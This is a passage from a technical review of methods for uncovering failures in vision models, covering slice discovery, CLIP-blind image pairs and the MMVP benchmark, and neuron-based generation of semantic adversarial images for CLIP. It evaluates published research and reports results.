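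A third possibility is that neither space contains the relevant property. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that training teaches deep networks to ignore irregularities such as noise and differences in sharpness, so clustering embeddings will miss failures that these cause. They instead describe each X-ray by how its signal is distributed between coarse and fine detail, and cluster the resulting profiles. The network's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. But the flagged X-rays in the study by Jain and colleagues were blurry and dark, so CLIP embeddings keep some of this information. The spectral profile is also something people chose to measure, so using it amounts to adding an attribute to the list.

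### Whether people describe the groups correctly

A group of pictures is useful only when someone can say what the model gets wrong. An engineer who decides that a detector misses stop signs in snow may spend months collecting snowy pictures, which is wasted effort if the description is wrong. Earlier evaluations mostly tested whether a person could find a description that fit most of the group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether the model actually performs worse on pictures that match such descriptions.

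They showed 15 people 40 slices from an object detection task, with 20 images for each slice. The slices came from Domino and from PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm. As a baseline, they also showed random selections of images on which the model had failed. In total, they collected 180 descriptions of where the model might perform poorly. To test a description, the researchers gathered up to 40 new images that matched it, using CLIP to find candidates and checking them by hand. They then compared the model's accuracy on these images, Φ, with its accuracy on the whole class, *D*:

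gap = accuracy(*D*) − accuracy(Φ)

A description counted as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold, for example 0.2. If the model finds 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 0.37, so the description "stop signs in snow" counts as correct.

People were more likely to give a correct description when they saw slices from Domino or PlaneSpot than when they saw random errors. But the number of images in a slice that matched a person's description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. This makes sense because a slice consists mostly of failures. If 15 of 20 missed stop signs are in snow, but the model found 500 other snowy stop signs in the test set, its accuracy in snow is 97%. People who saw the same slice also often described it differently, so one person's reading of a slice is not enough. Johnson and colleagues conclude that engineers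 should treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on new images.

### Starting from concepts or hypotheses

Recent methods try to avoid the step in which someone has to guess what a cluster means. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from these alone. To find the concepts behind its errors, CB-SLICE overrides each one in turn and measures how much the output changes:

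*Tᵢ* = (1 − *ĉᵢ*) · KL(*ŷ* with concept *i* off ‖ *ŷ*) + *ĉᵢ* · KL(*ŷ* with concept *i* on ‖ *ŷ*)

Here *ĉᵢ* is the probability the model gives to concept *i*, *ŷ* is its class prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *ĉᵢ* is 0.6 and the divergences are 1.0 with the concept off and 0.2 with it on, the score is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts, clusters the misclassified examples by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership.

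Konforti and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on four datasets with known weak slices. The figures show what share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members belong to the known slice, on average.

| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | GEORGE, ordinary network | Domino, concept model | GEORGE, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
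| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE searches the tested model's own representation and mostly does better than Domino, which relies on CLIP. The model's own dimensions can therefore work very well if its designers have trained it to store named concepts in them. Named concepts also make the explanations more specific. In one test, the model mistook some landbirds for waterbirds. It classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the explanation a person would probably give, watery backgrounds, is incomplete. In one slice, CB-SLICE traced the errors to the concept "medium size", which the model had predicted incorrectly. About 94% of the birds with that label in the dataset are waterbirds.

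However, CB-SLICE had information that the competing methods lacked. For Waterbirds, the model learned from annotations of 112 bird features as well as the backgrounds. Someone has to supply such a list or generate it with another model, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse if the list is incomplete, which is the same problem as the eleventh attribute. A sparse autoencoder can instead extract features from a trained network, and researchers have attributed language models' benchmark errors to such features.

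Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the usual order by starting with descriptions. A language model proposes circumstances in which an object detector might fail, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A vision-language model, which processes images together with text, then looks at each object and answers yes or no to whether the description fits. The method turns its raw scores for the two answers, *z*, into a number between 0 and 1:

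match = exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) / (exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) + exp(*z*ₙₒ))

Scores of 2 for yes and 0 for no give a match strength of 0.88. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger. This lets it test relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which separate tags like "bicycle" and "occluded" express poorly.

For the evaluation, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 kinds of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of a similar set for image segmentation. On average, 73% of the method's ten best matches for each kind of detection failure were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which combines tags, and 28% for FACTS, which clusters embeddings. FACTS works on whole images, so the researchers had to count an image as an error if the detector made any mistake in it. The discovered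 failures also helped with repair. Giving more weight in training to bicycles behind people raised a standard detection score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training on bicycle pictures raised it only to 28.6.

Descriptions that the language model proposed from general knowledge reached 62% on their own, while those derived from the test images reached only 21%. Most of the success therefore came from guessing what is hard for detectors in general, before looking at the one under test. The benchmark may favour such guesses because it contains only failures that experts had recognised and described. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers for every object outside those failures, so a failure that depends on a distinction only one network makes would not appear.

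Results also depend heavily on the dataset. In the same study, Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds but only 0.24 to 0.27 on NICO++, which has more complex links between objects and their surroundings. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino on Waterbirds with an ordinary network. They took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare, because the official validation set contains many more of them. This may explain part of the difference, since larger groups are easier to find.

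Slice discovery is also spreading beyond images. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent's logs to group tests by how the agent works on them, so that developers can rerun a few tests from each group after a change.

### Failures too rare to form a group

All these methods need enough labelled examples of the failure for it to stand out. The planted rare subtypes in the Domino study made up between 1% and 10% of their class. The rarest subtype in the GEORGE study was the digit 8, after the researchers had removed most 8s from the set. It made up 1.2% of its class, and GEORGE found it in 80% of runs.

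If one pedestrian in a thousand wears a certain kind of clothing, a test set of 10,000 labelled pedestrians would include about ten people dressed that way. If the detector missed all ten and 5% of everyone else, it would make roughly 510 errors. A clustering algorithm might still find the ten if the embedding placed them close together and far from the other errors, but it could easily treat them as noise. If only one pedestrian in 100,000 wore the clothing, there would be a 90% chance that the test set contained nobody dressed that way, in which case no choice of embedding would help.

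Slice discovery can only find failures among examples that somebody has collected, whereas the generative searches of the previous section can in principle produce new pictures. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method is limited by what the data covers, even though a language model can propose failures that the data does not contain. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give engineers a false sense of security about slices it misses. If such a tool finds no weak group, the model may have none, the embedding may have scattered the failures, or the test set may contain too few of them.

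## Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

Slice discovery needs labelled examples and enough failures to form a group. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that needs neither. It looks for two pictures that clearly differ but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, and one such pair is enough to suggest a failure. The search was meant to find failures in vision-language models, many of which use CLIP's image network as their encoder. An adapter, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of a question. The language model never receives the picture itself, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

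### Two encoders that disagree

Suppose the toy pedestrian detector places a picture of a man in asphalt-grey trousers and a picture of a grey roadside post at the same point, (0.9, 0.1). Any rule that uses only these two numbers must treat the pictures alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. We can know this without a label for either picture, as long as we have some way to tell that they show different things.

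For this purpose, Tong and colleagues used DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on pictures without any text. CLIP learned from captions, few of which mention which way a dog is facing. DINOv2's training has no such filter, and earlier work had found that encoders of its kind capture more visual detail. For two pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂, the search requires

cos(*C*(*x*₁), *C*(*x*₂)) > 0.95 and cos(*D*(*x*₁), *D*(*x*₂)) < 0.6

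where *C* and *D* are the embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. The first condition alone would also return near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same dog in the same pose. The second alone would return a great many unrelated pictures. A pair that meets both, which Tong and colleagues call a CLIP-blind pair, probably differs in something that DINOv2 represents and CLIP's embedding barely reflects.

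The search takes little compute, because each picture passes through each encoder only once and the rest is comparing vectors. A collection of a million pictures contains about 500 billion pairs, so even an unusual kind of collision may turn up. Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of pictures from the web.

DeepXplore also used disagreement between networks in place of labels, but it compared their final answers. Comparing representations lets us search before anyone has written a question or defined a task. The search can't find a difference that both encoders miss. DINOv2 may also separate two pictures because of a difference that doesn't matter, so a person has to check the candidate pairs.

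### From pairs to questions

The researchers examined the pairs by hand, identified the detail that CLIP had missed in each, and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The test, called the Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions, one for each picture. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25% on average (0.5 × 0.5).

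A model that ignored the pictures and always gave the same answer to the same question would get half the questions right but none of the pairs. Some real models come close to this. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model built on CLIP, got 54.7% of questions and 18.7% of pairs right, which is 164 questions and 28 pairs. The model must therefore have answered exactly one question correctly in 108 of the 150 pairs. If a question has two possible answers and the correct one differs between the pictures, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer for both. Qwen2-VL-7B got 69.0% of questions and 41.3% of pairs right, so it answered exactly one question correctly in 83 pairs.

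Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. The published model scores are shares of pairs, not questions, so they are not directly comparable with this figure. But the volunteers missed about 13 of the 300 questions on average, so their average score for pairs must lie between 91.4% and 95.7%.

In late 2023, the best model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4V, which got 38.7% of pairs right. Google's Gemini was the only other model above 25%. Tong and colleagues tested whether the wording was to blame. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the two answer options and 37.3% when they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They concluded that the fault lay in the visual part of the system. The experiment shows that the format of the options mattered little, but a language model that received the visual detail and failed to use it could produce the same result.

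### Nine patterns, and whether larger encoders solve them

Tong and colleagues then gave GPT-4 all the questions and answer options and asked it to find general patterns, and it proposed nine. To see whether newer and larger models of CLIP's type had the same weaknesses, they rewrote some of the questions as captions, added a few and assembled 15 pairs for each pattern. A model solves a pair if it matches both captions to the right pictures. The table shows the percentage of pairs solved by three of the ten models they tested.

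| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP (0.4 billion parameters) | DFN (1.0 billion) | EVA02 (5.0 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation to other objects | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
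| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

Tong and colleagues report that more parameters and training data helped with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state. The best result on either was 11 of 15 pairs. The count of two is uncertain, because a single pair changes a score by 6.67 percentage points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting individual values for this reason. DFN, for example, solved eight pairs on viewpoint, only two fewer than on colour. The evidence of weakness on orientation, specific features and text is stronger, since none of the ten models solved more than four of the 15 pairs on any of these.

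Training CLIP further does not necessarily help. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* reports averages of 19% and 24% for two methods that continue training a larger version of CLIP on captioned pictures. In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead connect CLIP's encoder to an image generator whose weights stay fixed. They adjust the encoder so that the generator can better reconstruct each picture from its embedding, which trains the encoder to keep details that captions omit. They report significantly better results on the nine patterns than with the original CLIP.

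### Whether systems built on CLIP inherit its weaknesses

Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with those of vision-language models. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's encoder. The researchers took this as evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to such models.

Each correlation is based on only nine points, so the 95% confidence interval for a value of 0.71 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Google's Bard and Gemini, whose encoders were not public, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, about the same as the two systems known to use CLIP. Some patterns may be hard for any model that learned from captioned pictures. GPT-4V had a lower correlation, 0.31.

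Tong and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing part of the CLIP vectors in the original LLaVA with vectors from DINOv2 and retraining the system. The share of pairs it solved rose from 5.5% with CLIP alone to 18.7% with three quarters DINOv2, then fell to 13.4% with DINOv2 alone. Across the same three versions, its score for following instructions dropped from 81.8 to 75.8 and then 68.5, presumably because DINOv2's vectors have no connection to language. Giving the language model both sets of vectors in alternation avoided this loss, and the system solved 16.7% of the pairs. The same change to LLaVA-1.5 raised the share of pairs solved from 24.7% to 31.3%.

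The choice of encoder therefore affects the result. But the search selected pairs whose two pictures have clearly different DINOv2 embeddings, and the version of LLaVA that relied on DINOv2 alone still failed on almost 87% of the pairs. Different embeddings are evidently not enough if the rest of the system does not use the difference. *BRAVE* (2024) compared vision-language models with different encoders and found that most scored below 25% on MMVP, so the difficulty is not specific to CLIP.

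### What a high cosine similarity leaves open

A high cosine similarity between two vectors does not show that a detail is gone. In the toy detector, two pictures with a high similarity received opposite answers. The same can happen above the search's threshold. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, but a detector can still distinguish them by the sign of the second entry.

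Li, Koh and Du (2024) raise a further objection in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector for the whole picture and one vector for each small patch, with 576 patches in the version they studied. Tong and colleagues measured similarity between the summary vectors, but the language model in LLaVA receives the patch vectors. Two pictures could have almost identical summary vectors and still differ in the vectors for the patches that show the dog's head.

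To test this, Li, Koh and Du compared CLIP with vision-language models that use the same encoder with the same frozen weights. CLIP chose between captions by cosine similarity. The researchers asked the other models "Does this figure show …?" with each caption filled in, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The table gives the percentage of pairs solved; random guessing would solve 25%. The last row comes from What'sUp, a test whose paired pictures differ only in where an object is placed.

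| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaMA-3-V-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| Caption version of MMVP | 20.7 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Left or right of an object | 1.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 |

A language model's only information about a picture comes from the encoder. If LLaVA distinguishes left from right in 93% of pairs, the encoder's output must contain that information, even though CLIP itself scores far below chance.

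Li, Koh and Du also retrained LLaVA to use only the summary vector, and its score on left and right fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. The starting figure is lower than in the table because they used a training method that needs fewer resources for both versions. The result partly supports Tong and colleagues, since the detail is either missing from the summary vector or very hard to extract from it. Training CLIP on LLaVA's data did not help, and neither did a stronger text encoder.

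They also turned LLaVA into an embedding model that, like CLIP, compares pictures and captions by cosine similarity. It solved 95.1% of the left-right pairs when it processed the picture together with the question, but none when it processed the picture alone. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't cause the failure. An embedding computed without a question has to work for every possible question, and most of those questions may have the same answer for both pictures in a pair.

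This evidence is close to conclusive for left and right, but weaker for the CLIP-blind pairs, because LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 64% of them and LLaMA-3-V on half. The encoder may have lost those details, or the language models may have failed to use them. Li, Koh and Du also limit their conclusion to one version of CLIP's encoder and the models built on it.

Studies of other tests and of single failures point to both causes. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear classifiers trained on frozen encoder features could determine, for example, whether two circles overlap. The full vision-language models failed at this even though the information had reached the language model. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that a language model can make up for much of the loss when researchers deliberately weaken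 CLIP's features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports, however, that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply.

In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a later LLaVA model's CLIP encoder and examine two of the model's MMVP failures. In one picture, a hand in a knitted glove holds a cup, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. Features for gloves were active, and the answer became correct when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". The encoder had detected the glove, but the language model had apparently not connected it with the word "hand". In the other picture, an elderly person stands with a walker, but the model answered "sitting". Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active,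 and switching them off changed the answer to "standing", so in this case the encoder's output was misleading.

A model's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) selected 101 images on which GPT-4V had failed, all from pairs with similar CLIP embeddings. GPT-4o answered 60.4% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly, but described the relevant detail correctly in 84.2% of cases. The right answer was always "no", so a general tendency to say yes could explain part of the gap. Still, GPT-4o must have received the visual details it described correctly.

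One part of the original causal claim holds up well, that CLIP's summary vector obscures many visible differences. The other part, that vision-language models fail because their encoder has lost the detail, may hold for some pairs and not for others, and we can't tell which from cosine similarity. This matters for repair because if a simple classifier can read the detail from the patch vectors, engineers should work on the adapter or the language model, and a new encoder may achieve little. The cause is less important for finding failures. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reused the search with a slightly looser threshold for CLIP (0.9) and a stricter one for DINOv2 (0.55), and took the 200 pairs most similar in CLIP as starting points for a new set of tests.

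### Visual blind spots in 2025 and 2026

Few MMVP scores have been published for the strongest recent models. Wizwand's *vision understanding* leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 86.33% without specifying whether this refers to questions or pairs. It is probably questions, because 259 of 300 questions is 86.33%, while no whole number of the 150 pairs gives that percentage. In that case, GPT-5 solved between 72.7% and 86.0% of the pairs, about twice GPT-4V's score but still below the volunteers' score.

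Scoring rules also make other comparisons unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B solved 18.7% of pairs. Li, Koh and Du, who had converted the questions into captions, report 36.0%. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives chance accuracy on the caption version as 50%, while Li, Koh and Du give it as 25%.

Newer tests still expose basic failures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. A question counted as solved if a model got it right in at least one of three attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of all the questions but only 27.5% of those on counting and 56.5% of those on relative orientation. One picture shows a fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look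 to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models answered, in every attempt, that the fox was looking at the viewer. In another picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto", and all four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout". Su and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may come from reasoning or expectation as much as from vision.

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked graduate students in October 2025 for questions that are easy for people but had stumped leading models. On the questions with pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 58.7%. No model exceeded 60% on counting objects in pictures. Counting and orientation were already among the nine patterns of 2023, so these weaknesses have lasted through several generations of models.

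These percentages don't measure everyday error rates, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, and Santelmo and colleagues started from known failures. A harder selection would lower the scores even if the models stayed the same.

### A fixed set of failures and a repeatable search

MMVP consists of image pairs that one version of CLIP could not tell apart. A high score shows that a model can distinguish those pairs, but it is weak evidence that the model can distinguish others. A model with a different encoder may confuse images that CLIP distinguishes, and MMVP contains no such pairs.

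Selection also makes progress look faster than it is. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a researcher includes the question after seeing one wrong answer, the same model will average 50% on that question the next day without having improved. Santelmo and colleagues found substantial gains between successive generations of the same model families. Selection could account for part of these gains, although real improvement probably explains much of them.

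Memorisation could also explain high scores on MMVP, which has been public since 2024 and uses pictures from widely used collections. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions in which the correct answer changes. Many models kept their original answer, so their high accuracy on the familiar versions may have come from memory. It is unknown whether memorisation affects MMVP scores, but a high score alone cannot rule it out.

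An old set of questions can still expose defects, such as a model's inability to tell whether a butterfly's wings are open, and can show whether an update has brought back a failure that developers had fixed. To discover new failures, developers would have to repeat the search. They could replace CLIP with the encoder of the model they are about to release, compare it with DINOv2 on new pictures, and write questions about the pairs that the encoder represents as nearly the same but DINOv2 represents as different. Only writing the questions takes much human work. The developers of a closed model can do this easily, but outsiders have no access to its encoder, so they must search a public one and hope that the closed model fails on similar pairs.

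Comparing patch vectors as well as summaries would address part of the objection by Li, Koh and Du, but the search would still depend on a reference encoder that represents details the tested encoder misses. As tested encoders improve, more of the disagreements will come from irrelevant differences or from DINOv2's own errors, so people will have to discard more of the candidates unless the reference improves too.

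## Unrelated concepts that share a neuron in CLIP

Comparing embeddings shows which pictures CLIP confuses, but not what inside the network causes the confusion. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) starts instead from the neurons that help produce the embedding. If one neuron responds to both elephants and dogs, an elephant in the background might lead CLIP to classify a picture of a cat as a dog. The paper's method describes such overlaps in words, then uses an image generator to make pictures that exploit them. The method assumes that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, several researchers disputed this assumption, mainly for language models.

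### Earlier attacks based on a network's features

Two earlier projects had shown that people who understand what a network responds to can use that knowledge to make it fail. The first was the activation atlas, presented by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps what the image classifier InceptionV1 has learned, based on its activations for a million images. Each cell of the map shows what an average of similar activations represents and is labelled with the class that the average most supports. One map suggested that the network recognised woks partly by the noodles that often appear in photographs of them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, adding noodles to the corner of a picture of another pan fooled the network 45% of the time, and some other attacks that people designed this way succeeded 93%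 of the time.

The second discovery was that written text can make CLIP misclassify images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when someone attached a handwritten note reading "iPod".

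In both projects, a person had to study the network, notice a promising feature and design the attack. Gandelsman and colleagues automate most of this work.

### How a neuron affects the output

CLIP's image encoder keeps one vector for each patch of a picture and one more, the class token, which becomes the picture's embedding at the end. In the version that Gandelsman and colleagues mainly studied, the vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. First, attention heads carry information between the vectors, including from the patches to the class token. Then neurons process each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vectors. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by its own vector *w*, which is the same for every picture.

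The simplest way to measure a neuron's influence is to ignore the later layers and calculate how its contribution to the class token directly affects the output. In CLIP, this direct effect is nearly the same for every picture, so it does little to explain why the model classifies one picture as a dog and another as a cat. It also leaves out everything the neuron adds to the patch tokens, which can reach the class token only through attention.

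A second way is to replace the neuron's activation with its average and observe how the output changes. This indirect effect includes the neuron's influence along every later path through the network. However, many of CLIP's neurons represent the same concept, and when one stops responding, others compensate, so a neuron can seem unimportant even though it normally contributes a lot.

Gandelsman and colleagues use an intermediate measure, which follows the neuron's contribution through the later attention heads and from each head straight to the output. For neuron *n* and picture *I*, this second-order effect is

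φ*ₙ*(*I*) = Σ*ₕ* Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ*(*I*) · *aₕᵢ*(*I*) · *uₕ*

Here *pᵢ* is the neuron's activation at position *i* (a patch or the class token), and *aₕᵢ* is the share of attention that head *h* gives to that position when it updates the class token. The vector *uₕ* is the neuron's fixed vector *w* after it passes through head *h* and the output layer. Only *p* and *a* depend on the picture. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2.0 on a patch that shows a dog's ear. A head that gives this patch 0.3 of its attention adds 0.6 times its vector *uₕ* to the embedding, and a head that gives it 0.05 adds 0.1 times its own vector.

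To compare the measures, the researchers replaced the effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages and had CLIP classify ImageNet pictures. Replacing the indirect effects reduced accuracy to 52.3%, while replacing the second-order effects reduced it to 29.6%, so the indirect measure had left out much of what these neurons do. The second-order effects were strongest in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the pictures.

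### Describing a neuron in words

Because a neuron's effect passes through many heads, it could point in a different direction for every picture. To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues took the pictures on which a neuron had its largest effects and computed the direction *r* along which these effects varied most. This direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% for indirect effects. Replacing every effect with its component along *r*, plus a constant, barely changed CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet, but the variation this leaves out could still matter for unusual pictures.

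CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space, so a program can compare *r* with the embeddings of words and write it as a weighted sum:

*r* ≈ γ₁*t*₁ + γ₂*t*₂ + … + γ*ₘtₘ*

Each *t* is the embedding of a word, and each γ is that word's weight, which may be negative. The program searches the 30,000 most common English words for the one that best fits the direction, then for the one that best fits what remains, and so on, recalculating the weights each time. With 128 words per neuron, CLIP's accuracy came close to its original level. This step would not work for an ordinary pedestrian detector, because its latent space contains no words.

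For one neuron, the leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The pictures on which this second neuron had the largest effects showed both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues consider it polysemantic, but three of its four leading words could also fit a single theme, such as expensive vehicles.

The longer lists also need caution, because a sum of 128 words chosen from 30,000 can approximate many directions in a 512-dimensional space. A close fit therefore does not show that the neuron responds to every word in the list. A better test is whether pictures of the listed things mislead CLIP.

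### From words to misleading pictures

A tester first chooses a true class and a wrong one, e.g. cat and dog, and subtracts their text embeddings:

*v* = embedding of "dog" − embedding of "cat"

The more a picture's embedding points along *v*, the more CLIP favours "dog" over "cat". From layers 8 to 10, the program selects the 100 neurons whose directions have the largest dot products with *v*, whether positive or negative. These are the neurons that do most to separate the two classes. Each word *j* then receives a contribution score, summed over the selected neurons:

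score*ⱼ* = Σ*ₙ* γ*ₙⱼ* (*v* · *rₙ*)

The table shows the calculation for three invented neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "dog" (*v* · *r*) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Weight of "elephant" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Weight of "sofa" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Weight of "bucket" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |

"Elephant" scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, because it has large weights in neurons that favour "dog". "Sofa" has most of its weight in neuron 2, which favours "cat", so a sofa should help CLIP classify the picture correctly. "Bucket" has a negative weight in the same neuron, so a bucket should weaken the evidence for a cat.

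The program removes synonyms of the wrong class and passes the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model Llama 3, which writes 50 short picture descriptions. Each includes the word "cat" and as many of the listed words as possible, without mentioning dogs. The program picks ten suitable descriptions at random, and the image generator DeepFloyd IF draws ten pictures from each. People then remove any of the 100 pictures that show a dog or lack a cat. Gandelsman and colleagues call the remaining pictures that CLIP misclassifies "semantic" adversarial examples, because visible objects cause the error instead of small changes to pixels.

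The manual check is necessary because the language model may leave out the true class or mention the wrong one, and the image generator may not draw everything in the description. After the check, the correct answer is clearer than in many searches of a generator's latent space, where a picture may lie between two classes. For example, if a picture contains a cat and an elephant but no dog, "dog" is the wrong label.

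### How often the pictures fooled CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their method on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and compared it with three baselines. The first baseline used 100 random neurons, and the second described neurons by their indirect effects. The third ignored neurons and used the words whose embeddings were most similar to *v*. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

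| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 3.3 (0.9) | 6.3 (4.8) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 5.0 (2.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (1.9) |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 2.8 (3.7) | 1.0 (1.4) |

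The second-order method did best on every pair. Its advantage is clear for dogs and deer, and also for ships and trucks, where no baseline produced any misleading pictures. For birds and frogs, its advantage over the similar-words baseline is small compared with the variation between runs. For every pair except dogs and deer, at least 92% of the pictures failed to fool CLIP, but a tester who can easily generate more pictures needs only a few that succeed.

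If CLIP scores "deer" as a better match than "dog" for a picture of a dog, it won't answer "dog" even when given more than the two options used in these experiments. But it might choose an added option that names another object in the picture, and that answer would not be wrong.

Heat maps of the misleading pictures showed that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer and the true object least. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the selected neurons caused the error. A tester could check whether they did by switching them off and rerunning CLIP on the same pictures.

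Gandelsman and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignored interactions between neurons. For example, a neuron that adds evidence for "dog" may stay inactive when another neuron adds evidence for "frog", and the chosen words then have less effect than their scores suggest. The measure also leaves out neurons' effects on the attention patterns of later heads.

Describing the neurons requires no training, only running about 5,000 pictures through CLIP, and a tester can reuse the descriptions for any pair of classes until the model changes. Covering every pair takes more work, because people have to check the pictures made for each one. The ten CIFAR-10 classes form 90 pairs of a true and a wrong class, so at 100 pictures per pair, people would have to check 9,000 pictures. The 1,000 ImageNet classes form 999,000 pairs, which would require almost 100 million pictures, so developers would have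 to concentrate on confusions that could cause harm. The researchers also made CLIP confuse stop signs with yield signs, and they suggest training a model on such pictures before an attacker can exploit the weakness.

### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, as long as they seldom interfere. If so, a tester could expect arbitrary overlaps throughout the network.

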